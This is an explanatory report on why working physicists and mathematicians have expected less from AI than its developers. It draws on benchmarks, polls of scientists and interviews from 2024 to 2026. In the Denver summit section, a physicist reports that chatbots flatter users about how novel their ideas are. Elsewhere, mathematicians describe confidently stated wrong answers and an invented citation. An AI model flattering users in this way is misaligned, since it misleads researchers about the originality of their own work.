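# Expert disagreement about AI in physics and mathematics: why scientists have tended to expect less than AI developers

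## What exactly do scientists and AI developers disagree about?

Physicists and mathematicians have usually expected less from artificial intelligence (AI) in their own fields than the people who build it. But scientists who make the same prediction may have different doubts. One mathematician who says that AI will not transform mathematics may doubt that it can prove hard theorems. Another may accept that it can, but doubt that it can tell which theorems are worth proving. Evidence that AI can prove hard theorems would address the first doubt but not the second.

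The disagreement is about language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers train these programs on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues, then train them further to answer questions and work through problems. A frontier model is one of the most capable general models at a given date. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) uses "agent" to mean a language model plus software that gives it tools, so that it can search the literature or write and run code. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems that researchers use to score models. A proof assistant is software that checks every step of a formally written proof. Lean, which dates from 2013, is the proof assistant that mathematicians have adopted most widely, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026).

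As of December 2026, AI has proved or refuted several famous conjectures in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 claim about the distribution of prime numbers. In theoretical physics, AI agents match leading specialists at concrete calculations, but no AI has yet led a major discovery, according to a Chinese survey of the field, Huxiu's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026). Opinions from even a year earlier refer to much weaker systems.

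"AI developers" here means people who build frontier models, or lead that work, at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Executives are a small and unusually public part of that group. "Working scientists" means active researchers in physics or mathematics whose main job is outside an AI company.

Quite a few people have ties to both groups. Ernest Ryu was a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) when he used ChatGPT in October 2025 to settle a question from 1983 about an optimization method. A few months later he took leave to join OpenAI, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Ken Ono also took leave, from the University of Virginia, to join Axiom, a startup that applies AI to mathematics. Axiom does not build general frontier models, so he is a borderline case under the definition. Others collaborate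 without changing jobs. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic together found a result about the equations of fluid flow, according to Kakaes in *Transformation*, a column on AI and mathematics. Suvrat Raju, a physicist in Bengaluru, and Praneeth Netrapalli of Google DeepMind coordinated the physics benchmark TheoPhysEval. This report labels people by their main job at the time they spoke, so Ryu moved from one group to the other within months.

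### Five claims

1. AI speeds up routine research work. The mathematician Geordie Williamson told Quanta Magazine that he can run an experiment in 20 minutes that two years earlier would have taken two weeks. In physics, Abhijit Chakraborty of Virginia Tech told APS News (2026) that a chatbot turns four or five hours of coding into 10 to 15 minutes.
2. AI solves well-posed research problems, meaning questions precise enough that someone can judge a proposed answer right or wrong. In February 2026 a Google DeepMind agent solved six of ten questions that eleven mathematicians had taken from their own unpublished work, as Avigad (2026), in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, recounts. In physics, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems in TheoPhysEval.
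3. AI solves famous open problems, which are well-posed problems that many people have tried and nobody has solved. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how an internal OpenAI model, one that the company had not released, refuted a 1946 conjecture about distances between points. The nearest case in physics is the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory, which OpenAI announced in the autumn and which 4gravitons (2026), in *Yang-Mills Exists*, calls a longstanding problem in mathematical physics.
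4. AI chooses problems and builds theories. Many scientists call the skill of choosing "taste". In mathematics this would mean deciding, without a prompt, that some unexplored structure deserves study. In physics it would mean proposing what a theory of quantum gravity ought to explain, and then the theory.
5. AI replaces most researchers. In mathematics, that would leave departments with few people whose job is to prove theorems. In physics, one early sign that people might point to is that Raju is taking no new doctoral students for now, as Huxiu reports.

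People use "solve" to mean either solving a problem unaided or solving it with an expert's help, and the difference matters most for well-posed problems. When Ryu worked on his 1983 question, ChatGPT kept producing wrong proofs that contained useful steps. He picked out the correct steps, fed them back and tried again, and after about 12 hours over three days he had a simplified version of the result. The full proof took a few more days. *Nobel Prize-winning physicist and team use Claude AI to solve decades-old math* (Skuse, 2026) reports that the Nobel laureate Giorgio Parisi and Francesco Zamponi likewise had Claude's help with a decade-old puzzle about jamming, the way loose grains lock into a rigid pack. The TheoPhysEval agents, by contrast, got one prompt and no hints. Someone who doubts that AI "solves research problems" may mean unaided work, while someone who affirms it is thinking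 of work like Ryu's.

A well-posed problem can be modest. One of the fifty problems in TheoPhysEval is to find the Page time of a model black hole in four-dimensional spacetime, which is roughly when the entropy of the escaping radiation stops growing. Raju and others had already published the five-dimensional version. A solver has to find or recall that paper, adapt its equations, and write a script that handles awkward behaviour at the end points and computes the answer numerically. This took Raju about a day. Chandra and colleagues call such work "turn-the-crank" research, meaning that it is new and sometimes publishable but never a breakthrough.

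The agents excelled at calculation, which the benchmark measured, but calculation comes late in a piece of physics research. A theorist first has to construct a theory, ask a good question of it and turn that question into a calculation with a checkable answer. The team offers only impressions of how agents handle these earlier steps, and says so. In its experience, agents were poor at dropping an intractable problem for an easier one of equal interest, and when asked to invent problems they dwelt on details that a physicist would find dull. These impressions are informed by heavy use, but nobody has measured how well agents do the earlier steps.

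A case from mathematics shows how hard it can be to say whether people or an AI chose what mattered. Williamson and four colleagues wanted to know how large a certain quantity related to the ways of shuffling a deck of cards can get. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes and improves short programs, produced code that built very large higher-dimensional cubes inside the structure they were studying. Nobody had asked for cubes or known they were there, but the mathematicians read the code, noticed the cubes and decided that they mattered. An optimist can credit the AI with discovering a new object, while a sceptic can credit the five experts' good judgement and see the AI as a new instrument they used.

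Two people can accept the same results and still disagree. Suppose a physicist and a developer agree that agents save days of coding, get nearly every well-posed calculation right and have settled famous conjectures. The physicist thinks that taste in choosing problems comes from long acquaintance with a subject and that models won't acquire it by training on solved problems, while the developer thinks it is one more skill that later models will learn. Neither a score of 49 out of 50 on set calculations nor an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis would settle their disagreement, because the AI would be solving problems that people had posed.

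The split does not always follow profession, either. Chandra and colleagues, most of them university physicists, hold that human experts must set directions for current agents but decline to predict whether that will last. Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist who, like Raju, is a working scientist, told an audience of young researchers in March 2026, "AI will keep getting better and better at physics. We will not" (Chua, 2026, *Is ‘vibe physics’ the future?*).

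Whether AI will replace researchers is partly separate from whether it can build theories. Few researchers spend most of their time founding theories, and a field might need fewer people once calculation costs a few dollars. Until recently, some of the TheoPhysEval problems would have made a suitable first project for a beginner, but the team now advises against assigning them except as exercises. Academic jobs also depend on more than research. Avigad points out that many mathematicians owe their posts to the courses they teach for engineers and other non-mathematicians, and he worries separately about demand for those courses. Someone could therefore expect AI to have no taste at all and still expect far fewer mathematicians, or expect AI to become a brilliant theorist while demand for mathematics teaching stays high.

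### Proof and experiment

Mathematics and physics differ in how people confirm that an answer is right. A mathematical proof is a chain of steps from agreed axioms, and a reader can check each step without running an experiment. A proof assistant lets a computer do the checking. Alpöge, working with Claude, released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean than people have ever written.

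Volunteers certified the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what they established. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that its final theorem matched the Mathlib statement exactly, and several proof checkers, written by different authors in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

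Human judgement enters mainly through the wording of the statement to be proved, where it can matter a good deal. The Riemann hypothesis already had a vetted statement, but Yang–Mills theory needed more work. Douglas, Gross and colleagues, a committee of physicists that reviewed the result, found in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the object it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

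A theory in physics can be free of contradiction and still be false of the world, and only measurement can show whether it is. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes the field as "bound to the real world through experiment". Mathematical proof is a separate check, as Yang–Mills theory shows. Physicists relied on the theory for decades because its predictions matched their experiments, although no one had proved that it existed mathematically, and the eventual proof involved no new measurement.

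Observing the effects of quantum gravity would take a machine far beyond present technology, so AI could produce consistent theories that nobody can test, as Huxiu notes. Other parts of physics have many experiments, but the equipment limits how fast they can run. Sarah Demers, who chairs the physics department at Yale, works on an experiment near Chicago that looks for muons turning into electrons. In Quanta Magazine's *In an Age of AI, a Physicist Seeks What Endures* (2026), she welcomes AI's help in choosing magnet strengths and the position of the target, but the experiment still has to run. In *Physics Is Different*, Smidt (2026) argues that machine learning enters physics unevenly because standards of evidence vary from one part of the field to another.

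Ease of checking also affects the benchmarks. TheoPhysEval could include only problems with verifiable answers, which its makers found easier to write in areas such as quantum field theory than in others. The near-perfect score therefore applies to the part of physics that most resembles mathematics. Even on these problems, GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have failed several more than it had, until the experts rechecked their own solutions and found subtle errors.

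### Attitudes and forecasts

Attitude polls and probability forecasts both provide evidence about what people think of AI, and they are easy to confuse in a headline. In an attitude poll, people answer questions such as "Is AI good for science?" Their answers are value judgements, which no later event can prove wrong. A probability forecast is an estimate of the chance that something will happen by a given year, so anyone can compare it with the outcome once that year is over.

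Someone can dislike AI and still think it is capable. Demers has never typed anything into Claude or ChatGPT, in part because developers trained such models on other people's writing without proper credit. In the same interview, she says that the newest models are "massively speeding up calculations" in theoretical physics. She would probably count as a sceptic in a poll about attitudes, but might not in one about what the models can do. Ono is optimistic about AI in mathematical research but deeply concerned about what it will do to the training of mathematicians. A survey finding that most mathematicians are "concerned" is therefore of very little use to a forecaster.

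Much of what scientists say in interviews falls between the two forms. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Quanta Magazine in spring 2026 that within 20 years AI would surely produce mathematics better "in many measurable ways" than any human's, and that he would be shocked otherwise. His prediction has a date but no number, and people could argue in 2046 about which measures count. In the same article, Igor Pak of UCLA expected certain problems, such as whether sums like π + e can be written as fractions, to stay open for centuries, and doubted that AI could make any progress on them. His prediction is far easier to score, at least if he is wrong, because a single AI proof would refute it.

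Neither man gave a probability, so comparing their views with a developer's forecast requires guessing one. The date of a statement also matters. In spring 2026 Raju gave a frontier model a calculation he had never published, and it got the answer wrong. By September the leading models were solving about 60 percent of his growing collection of problems, and in October the best agent solved all but one. A physicist who told a pollster in April that AI could not do research-level calculations may have been describing what happened when he tried it.

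## What have polls of physicists and mathematicians found?

Polls show that many physicists and mathematicians use AI and that many are uneasy about it. Pollsters have mostly asked about use, benefits, worries and feelings, so the polls are a poor guide to what these scientists expect AI to achieve. Most of the polls relied on volunteers, so their percentages may be quite far from what the whole profession thinks.

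### Physicists

The Institute of Physics (IOP), the professional body for physicists in the UK and Ireland, surveyed its community in September and October 2024 and received 700 complete responses. According to *Physics for AI and AI for physics survey results* (IOP, 2024), 90 percent of respondents were members and 43 percent were at a senior career stage. About 40 percent were academics, and 30 percent worked in the private sector. Only 14 percent considered themselves expert in any AI technology.

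IOP asked whether AI "offers potential benefits to physics research and innovation", and 75 percent of respondents said yes. Among those who had used AI in their jobs, 83 percent said yes. IOP also asked whether the use of AI carries any concerns, and 69 percent said yes, so at least 44 percent of respondents must have said yes to both questions.

The key findings in IOP's full write-up give higher figures, with 97 percent of respondents thinking AI has some benefits and 90 percent thinking it poses some risks. IOP reached these figures by adding about 22 percent who thought AI *might* have benefits to the 75 percent who said it did, and about 21 percent who thought it *might* carry risks to the 69 percent who said it did. The word "might" appears in a summary box later in the document but not in the key findings. The question was only about *potential* benefits, so answering "maybe" is hardly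 a forecast that AI will help.

IOP also defined AI very broadly, including language models, logistic regression (a standard statistical method for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no outcome) and random forests (which combine the votes of many simple decision trees). Particle physicists were using AI methods by the early 1990s, and machine learning helped them find the Higgs boson in 2012. Respondents were most familiar with traditional machine learning, followed by generative AI. A particle physicist could therefore have said that AI benefits physics while thinking of software that sorts detector data. The survey also took place two years before the TheoPhysEval results, so it doesn't measure what physicists think of current models.

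In written comments, several respondents worried about losing physical understanding, and one feared "a generation of 'physicists' who don't know how to do real physics". No one mentioned loss of creativity, although Google DeepMind's policy team had listed it among the risks of AI for science. Perhaps few physicists in 2024 imagined AI doing the creative part of their work, but the omission is weak evidence of this because respondents may have been thinking about other things.

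IOP came closest to collecting forecasts at a workshop in November 2024. Forty people from universities and industry sorted ideas into periods of one, two and five years, then voted on which mattered most. They placed "agentic AI" in the one-to-two-year range and gave it 12 votes as an opportunity, compared with 29 for "physics-informed AI", which means building known physical laws into models. The votes show how promising participants found each opportunity, but IOP did not ask how likely anything was to happen.

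Other surveys of physicists have mostly asked how they use AI. *Strategic White Paper on AI Infrastructure for Particle, Nuclear, and Astroparticle Physics* (Aarts et al., 2025) reports 137 responses, collected from July to November 2024, to a 40-question survey that included questions about the AI tools people used and the computing they expected to need. Physics Today's *Recent physics degree recipients use AI at work for coding* describes how new physics graduates in the United States use AI in their jobs. Those with doctorates were more likely than those with bachelor's degrees to use it for hard mathematical problems.

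A survey described in *Toward a Community Roadmap for High Energy Physics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks particle physicists how effective they find existing AI methods and where those methods fall short of what the science needs. The results had not yet been synthesized when the roadmap appeared in May 2026. These questions cover physicists' views of current AI methods, not their expectations of future ones.

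Readers of Physics Magazine, which the American Physical Society publishes, answered a poll on the field's big unsolved questions between 28 July and 9 September 2025. *Big Mysteries Survey* (2026) analyses the 1,675 responses. The poll covered quantum mechanics, cosmology, black holes, quantum gravity and anthropic coincidences (features of the universe that seem suited to life), but it did not cover AI. A question on whether AI would help to solve any of these mysteries, and by when, would have been useful.

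### Disapproval and low expectations

In June 2026 Nature published a poll of 1,907 researchers from 75 countries, 38 percent of them in the United States. Nature's *Scientists have a bad case of AI FOMO* (2026) reports that 23 percent thought AI tools were having a positive effect on research, 31 percent thought the effect was negative, and nearly half said it depended on how people used the tools. Overall, 48 percent felt negative about AI, 30 percent felt positive and 22 percent were neutral.

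These totals combine scientists from all fields, so they can't show whether physicists or mathematicians are more pessimistic than biologists. A different survey, which Springer Nature and the consultancy TBI Communications ran in 2025 with just over 1,000 researchers, does separate results by field. *Researchers embrace AI. The disclosure gap is the challenge* (Trivedi, Matricardi and Kaindl, 2026) reports that mathematicians were more likely than others to say they did not plan to use AI. This was still a minority view, and it concerned only plans for their own work. Mathematicians may avoid AI because it is no good at their problems, or because they enjoy solving them themselves.

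Nature's poll suggests that many scientists find AI useful despite concerns about its risks. A quarter of respondents used AI daily, 26 percent weekly and 15 percent monthly, while 34 percent never used it. Nearly 60 percent felt they would be left behind if they did not use AI in their work. Yet 63 percent said that the risks of using tools such as language models to analyse data and literature outweigh the benefits. Even if every non-user held that view, at least 29 percent of respondents both held it and used AI.

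Researchers can disapprove of AI because they think it performs poorly or because they think it performs well. Alexander Gibson, a doctoral student in Brisbane, told Nature that using a language model to extract data from articles made his project feasible, but that the model made mistakes and the quality of the work did not improve. In Nature's similar 2023 poll, researchers worried that AI would contribute to unemployment, which makes most sense if AI can do a good part of the work. Both kinds of researcher could be among the 31 percent who see a negative effect, and a forecaster would want to separate them.

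Nature also asked about AI's effect at the time of the poll. A researcher could think that AI was harming science in June 2026, perhaps by filling journals with poor papers, and still expect it to settle a famous conjecture by the end of the year.

### Mathematicians in autumn 2026

Mathematicians' habits changed so quickly in 2026 that a poll could be out of date within months. Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4 percent in April to 25 percent in August. By August, 6 percent of new preprints credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

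The most detailed figures on mathematicians' opinions come from three graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who published their survey on 29 October. They had planned a small questionnaire to support a letter to their own department, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), a Chinese account of the work. It spread to nearly 60 institutions and drew anonymous answers from 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, and Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* report the main results, with percentages that generally refer to those who answered the question:

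- 69.9 percent thought they were less likely to stay in academic mathematics than a couple of months earlier, and 9 percent thought they were more likely to.
- 76.3 percent expected AI to make it harder to get a job with the prospect of tenure, and 6.9 percent expected it to become easier.
- 77 percent felt less motivated to do research, and 10 percent felt more motivated.
- 54.8 percent disliked using AI in their research, and 31 percent liked it.

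These young mathematicians are clearly unhappy about AI, but many also find it useful. Among those who described what they used it for, 85 percent used it to search the literature, 68 percent to look for errors, 54 percent to prove specific results and 13 percent to generate complete proofs. DeepTech reports that about 17 percent of all respondents paid $200 a month for the top ChatGPT subscription, mostly out of fear of falling behind. Most of them seem to dislike AI because it can do parts of their job, rather than because they doubt its ability.

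The career results are an imperfect measure of what respondents think AI will do. The first question in the list is about probability, but it covers only the respondent's own career and records only whether the probability went up or down. A student whose chance of staying fell from 90 to 85 percent counts the same as one whose chance fell from 90 to 10. The expectation of fewer jobs is also ambiguous, because it may reflect concerns about funding. Nearly 70 percent worried that research money was moving to private AI companies, and one respondent compared the $40,000 annual cost of a postdoctoral researcher with $2,000 of AI computing for a professor. A university could choose the AI to save money even if it were a good deal worse than the researcher.

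The students also asked about a future in which mathematicians only digest and explain proofs that AI has found. More than half of respondents said they would rather leave the field. Their answers show what they want from mathematics, but the students assumed in the question that AI would have this ability and didn't ask how likely this future is. All respondents answered before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

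Mark Hagen, a mathematician at the University of Bristol, collects written answers rather than percentages. *Informal questionnaire for researchers* (Hagen, 2026) has a long form with 14 open questions and a short one with six. Some questions are about the respondent's position in the profession and the economy, because Hagen wants readers to see how material circumstances shape opinions. He checks that each respondent has a real stake in mathematical research, then publishes the answers word for word, with or without a name. He calls the early answers "thoughtful and informative" but says the exercise is not a rigorous survey. The answers can show why a mathematician holds a view, but not how many others share it.

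One anonymous reader replied that multiple-choice questions would be more useful, because nobody knew what mathematicians thought "beyond the few who are vocal about their opinions". Hagen answered that he understood that others were planning such a survey with help from social scientists.

On 16 November, theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on a social network for mathematicians, posted the rules for an anonymous poll that began circulating that month. Anyone who has published an article in a mathematics journal in the past five years can take part, after signing in through ORCID, a registry that gives each researcher a unique identifier. Participants rate statements about AI in mathematics from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and can skip any of them. Once at least five people have rated a statement, those who rated it can see how the others voted. The rules do not provide for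 a public tally.

Participants can also add statements, which makes the poll flexible but means the wording depends on who takes part. Someone could post a dated prediction, such as "By 2030, AI will write most new proofs in number theory". The votes would be informative but would not give probabilities, because a mathematician who puts the chance at 60 percent and one who puts it at 95 percent might both click "agree".

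### Who answered

These samples may be unrepresentative despite their size. If Nature had drawn its 1,907 respondents at random from all scientists and all of them had replied, the 48 percent who felt negative would probably be within about two percentage points of the true share. But Nature recruited through its website, social media and an email newsletter, so respondents selected themselves, and a larger sample recruited the same way would not correct any resulting bias. If only 30 percent of scientists felt negative about AI but they were twice as likely as others to respond, they would make up 46 percent of respondents. Enthusiasts may instead have been more likely to respond, in which case the true share of negative scientists would be above 48 percent.

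Where a poll is advertised can also bias its results. In October 2025, *Survey on AI Tools in Mathematics* (Li, 2025) invited members of a Lean discussion forum to describe their use of AI. The invitation appeared in the forum's section on machine learning for proving theorems, and mathematicians who read that section probably know and like AI tools more than most of their colleagues do. Hagen's questionnaire may have drawn a different group, because theHigherGeometer's post sharing it especially encouraged mathematicians who felt they had little voice in the discussion about AI to respond. The MIT students' respondents were mostly at American institutions, and the students warn that these volunteers do not represent the whole mathematical community.

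The November poll uses ORCID to keep out random members of the public, but it still counts only mathematicians who care enough to sign in. The five-year rule also excludes some new PhDs whose first paper is still with a journal, as theHigherGeometer points out. The posted rule doesn't exclude mathematicians who now work for AI companies, so the results could mix the two groups a forecaster wants to compare.

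The same weakness is worse in petitions. In September 2026 more than 20 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, issued a declaration warning AI companies against treating open problems as mere benchmarks. DeepTech reports that over 7,200 mathematicians signed it within days. That is far more than answered any of the polls above, but there is no count of those who read the declaration and declined to sign.

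Studying what mathematicians publish avoids relying on volunteers. De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, checked every new submission in two areas of mathematics over five days in September for a statement about AI. This method can't distinguish authors who use AI without mentioning it from those who don't use it. It also measures behaviour rather than expectations, and mathematicians who used AI in September may disagree widely about what it will do in five years.

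### The missing forecast

At least one survey asked researchers how likely they thought a particular effect of AI was. IOP cites a 2023 survey of about 300 scientists with grants from the European Research Council, in which 84 percent of those in the physical sciences thought it "likely" or "highly likely" that AI would speed up the development of prototypes. This result is more relevant than most of those above because it concerns what researchers expect AI to be able to do. But the answers were not numerical probabilities, and speeding up prototypes is very different from discovering new physics.

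None of these polls asked a random sample of physicists or mathematicians for a dated probability that AI will produce a specified result. Such a poll might ask, "What is the probability that, by the end of 2028, an AI agent working without hints will derive a new result that a leading physics journal accepts?" The pollster could draw names at random from a society's membership list and follow up with people who did not reply. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a forecasting project, collects dated probabilities, but from a panel it has recruited. Interviews with working scientists don't provide such probabilities, but an interviewer can ask whether someone who dislikes AI also thinks it will fail.

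## What do working scientists say when they explain their views?

Interviews give the reasons for scientists' views, which polls mostly leave out. Scientists who doubt what AI can do in their field tend to say that its mistakes take too long to find, that it gives consensus answers, that it is poor at choosing problems, or that physics depends on experiments. AI's successes during 2026 greatly weakened the complaints about mistakes and consensus answers, especially in mathematics. They are much less relevant to the doubts about choosing problems and about experiments.

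Interviews can't show how common these views are, because journalists choose whom to interview. They often pick famous people, or whoever is at the conference they are covering. The Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz appears in two reports from one physics meeting in March, in an article in November and in his own essay, so a reader who counted articles would count him four times. The physicists Kagan-Kans interviewed for the November article were theorists, who do the kind of calculation that AI speeds up most. Experimentalists might have given a very different impression.

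Daniel Spielman, a mathematician at Yale, complained in February 2026 that people at AI companies write almost all the papers about using language models, which makes the papers seem like advertising, according to Scientific American's *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI*. He was one of eleven mathematicians behind First Proof, the set of ten questions from unpublished research on which a Google DeepMind agent scored six. According to *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, a post on the mathematician's blog Silicon Reckoner, press coverage had a "markedly different" tone once journalists had a test to write about that the industry had not sponsored. Some of the change in tone during early 2026 may therefore reflect who was talking to journalists.

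### Mathematicians, 2024 to 2026

In late 2024 Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems designed by more than 60 mathematicians. Around that time it interviewed Evan Chen, an expert on mathematical olympiads, and three Fields medalists: Terence Tao, Timothy Gowers and Richard Borcherds. All four thought that AI could in principle automate mathematical research. Borcherds guessed that it would overtake people in about ten years, though the only bounds he gave were "not in the next year, and almost certainly in the next 100 years". Tao thought it very unlikely that AI would do research unassisted within three or four years, but said it might within a decade if someone paid for the mathematical equivalent of the Manhattan Project.

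Their doubts were mainly about training data. Tao said that a model may have only a dozen relevant papers to learn from in a specialized area. Mathematicians also publish finished proofs and leave out their failed attempts, so training data rarely shows how someone changes strategy when an approach doesn't work. A graduate student learns this by trying bad ideas and hearing from an expert what was wrong with them.

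This kind of doubt can go away if developers find other data. The interviewees suggested recording mathematicians as they correct an AI's mistakes, and using proof assistants to generate many checked examples. Epoch AI also suggested reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reasoning that leads to right answers. Borcherds gave little weight to the broader claim that AI can never do certain kinds of mathematics because it doesn't understand them. Strong chess players had told him the same about chess computers 20 or 30 years earlier, and the computers kept improving.

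A year later, mathematicians were describing more modest uses. *The Social Proof*, an essay from December 2025, draws on a year of interviews with 30 mathematicians, from doctoral students to emeritus professors. They were using AI to search the literature, typeset handwritten notes and write code. Many had also noticed that it was becoming good at technical lemmas, the small statements used as steps in a longer proof.

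Invented citations were a major complaint. Thomas Bitoun, who works in Shanghai, used Google's Gemini to find the source of a conjecture attributed to Jean-Pierre Serre, after experts had failed to help him. Gemini found it, but in the same response it also cited a reference that did not exist. Thomas Leblé, in Paris, disliked working through a chat window because each small correction produced a new text that he had to check from the beginning.

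The essay predicts that AI will soon serve mathematicians as infrastructure for search and understanding, rather than as an "ultimate prover". The interviews only weakly support this prediction, because nearly all the questions were about past work, such as the last time the mathematician had started a new problem or looked for a lemma. Since such questions don't require speculation, they are good for learning what people do but reveal little about what they expect.

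In February 2026, four members of the First Proof team explained their doubts to the New York Times, in an interview that The Star reprinted as *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026). A high school student had written to one of them, the Fields medallist Martin Hairer, worried that AI would make mathematicians useless. Hairer had replied that mathematics was "quite 'safe'". He had seen no plausible example of a language model "coming up with a genuinely new idea and/or concept". In the models' answers to research questions, he found long explanations of the easy steps and very little about the crux. The answers sounded equally confident whether they were right or wrong, and he found it "intellectually painful" to work out which.

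Tamara Kolda, who runs a consultancy called MathSci.ai, was disappointed for a similar reason. The AI ignored key information in her problem and was inconsistent about it. She also had an objection that has little to do with ability, which New Savanna's *Three mathematicians are not impressed with the ability of AI* (2026) quotes from the original interview. Companies promote AI as a colleague, but Kolda enjoys arguing with colleagues with their own outlooks, and an AI "has whatever viewpoint I tell it to have".

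The same blog post includes an exchange with Hairer that the reprint omits. When the interviewer suggested that he wasn't impressed, Hairer disagreed and said he had at times been "actually quite impressed" by how well a model could string known arguments together with a few calculations in between. Someone who read only the reprint, or only the blog post's title, would think him more dismissive than he was.

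His team had tried ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think, and the DeepMind agent did much better by the end of the month. In June, First Proof ran a second, stricter round with new questions. Castelvecchi (2026) reports in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* that the best model again solved six of ten. At that point it was still reasonable to say that leading mathematicians were ahead on research questions.

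That was harder to say by late July, when the International Congress of Mathematicians met in Philadelphia. In May, an internal OpenAI model had refuted Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances, and days before the congress, Claude had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* describes conversations at the congress with more than 20 mathematicians. To the reporter's surprise, many were optimistic about their own work, at least for the near future.

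Yu Deng of the University of Chicago, who had just won a Fields Medal, expected AI to help mathematicians rather than replace them, filling in technical details while people came up with theories and frameworks. As AI got stronger, he said, "we'll redefine what are technical details". The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg made much the same argument in a 2014 book, writing that whenever computers take over some kind of research, mathematicians reclassify it as computation and move on to something else. This has been true of every earlier generation of computers, but it will stop being true if AI ever learns to do the new work as quickly as people can define it.

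Some mathematicians already worked the way Deng described. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student at Brandeis, paid $200 a month for AI that filled gaps in his proofs and reviewed his drafts. He always began with his own picture of the project, then told the AI which papers to read and which approach to follow. Alonso Castillo-Ramirez needed a cellular automaton (a grid of cells that change according to a fixed rule) with special properties, and got ChatGPT to construct one. He thought the automaton would have been very difficult to find even with a computer program, but it was only one part of a larger project.

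Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal the same week and was about to join OpenAI's safety team, expected AI to become "robustly superhuman" at professional mathematicians' work very soon. Several mathematicians at the congress thought AI would not be good at building theories. Tsimerman replied that people had once said AI would never do mathematics, and later that it would do contest problems but never research. Greg Burnham, who works on benchmarks at Epoch AI, thought mathematicians too often comment on what AI can do now without asking where it is heading. He also thought the evidence so far did not show whether AI would reach a ceiling on new ideas.

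In late 2024 Tao was discussing whether AI could do research on its own, but by July 2026 he was asking what people should do about it. Howlett reports in *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse* that Tao spoke of "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices" in a lecture at the congress. Mathematicians pursue several goals, including solving problems, understanding why things are true and building a community, and in the past an advance on one usually helped with the others. Tao thought mathematics was "very, very close" to a case where AI proves a major result that no human can understand or explain.

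The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* found that reactions in August ranged from indifference to an existential crisis. Indifference was less common in the autumn. On 6 October OpenAI released more than 700 AI-written papers that settled over 300 open problems, and Huxiu reports that some mathematicians stayed up all night reading them, afraid that years of their own plans had become worthless. The Royal Society in London held an emergency meeting later that month, where one participant, a theoretical physicist, said that this might be the end of mathematics as we know it. After the Riemann hypothesis was proved in November, Mowshowitz (2026) collected reactions under the heading "Most People Did Not Expect This at All" in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

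No one interviewed the same group of mathematicians throughout, so some of the apparent change may come from whom journalists chose to interview. Statements by the same person at different times are better evidence. Hugo Duminil-Copin, a Fields medallist, was one of the 30 mathematicians in *The Social Proof*, where he hoped for a tool that could rewrite a proof in a different style, with more or less detail. Ten months later he said that OpenAI's October papers had all but flattened his field of research.

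### Physicists in 2026

At the American Physical Society's Global Physics Summit in Denver in March 2026, an APS News reporter asked physicists what had surprised them most about AI. Nearly all of them mentioned how fast it was improving (*How are physicists feeling about AI?*, 2026). They were much less impressed by its ideas. Theodore MacMillan, a doctoral student at Stanford, said AI has a limited ability to generate new ideas. He added that chatbots flatter users about how novel an idea is, which makes them an unreliable guide to what others have already done.

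These physicists discussed several kinds of AI. Simona Mei of Université Paris Cité praised networks that analyse images of galaxies, which had helped to cut contamination from image artefacts by 70 percent. She also worried that AI's tendency towards consensus could harm originality, a concern that applies much more to chatbots than to software for finding faint galaxies. Several interviewees called themselves "cautiously optimistic", and many thought it nearly impossible to predict what AI would be able to do.

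Chua reports that Schwartz told young physicists in a session on careers that language models would surpass human intelligence within five years. His evidence was that the models' number of parameters, the values adjusted during training, was growing roughly tenfold each year, while people were not getting much smarter. He suggested that a theory of everything may be beyond human understanding, as chess is beyond cats, and that with AI's help physics could have 10,000 Einsteins a century instead of one.

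The number of parameters is a poor measure of intelligence, so this argument doesn't justify Schwartz's confidence. It is also unclear what he meant by "surpassing human intelligence." In an essay that appeared the same month, he estimated that AI would outperform people in every domain in about ten years, so he may have meant something less than that here.

The next speaker, Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, strongly disagreed. Speaking for himself rather than the company, he said that asking questions is the essence of good physics and is "at least so far, 100% our domain". He argued that language models give the consensus response to hard questions, and that physicists are at their best when they give a different one.

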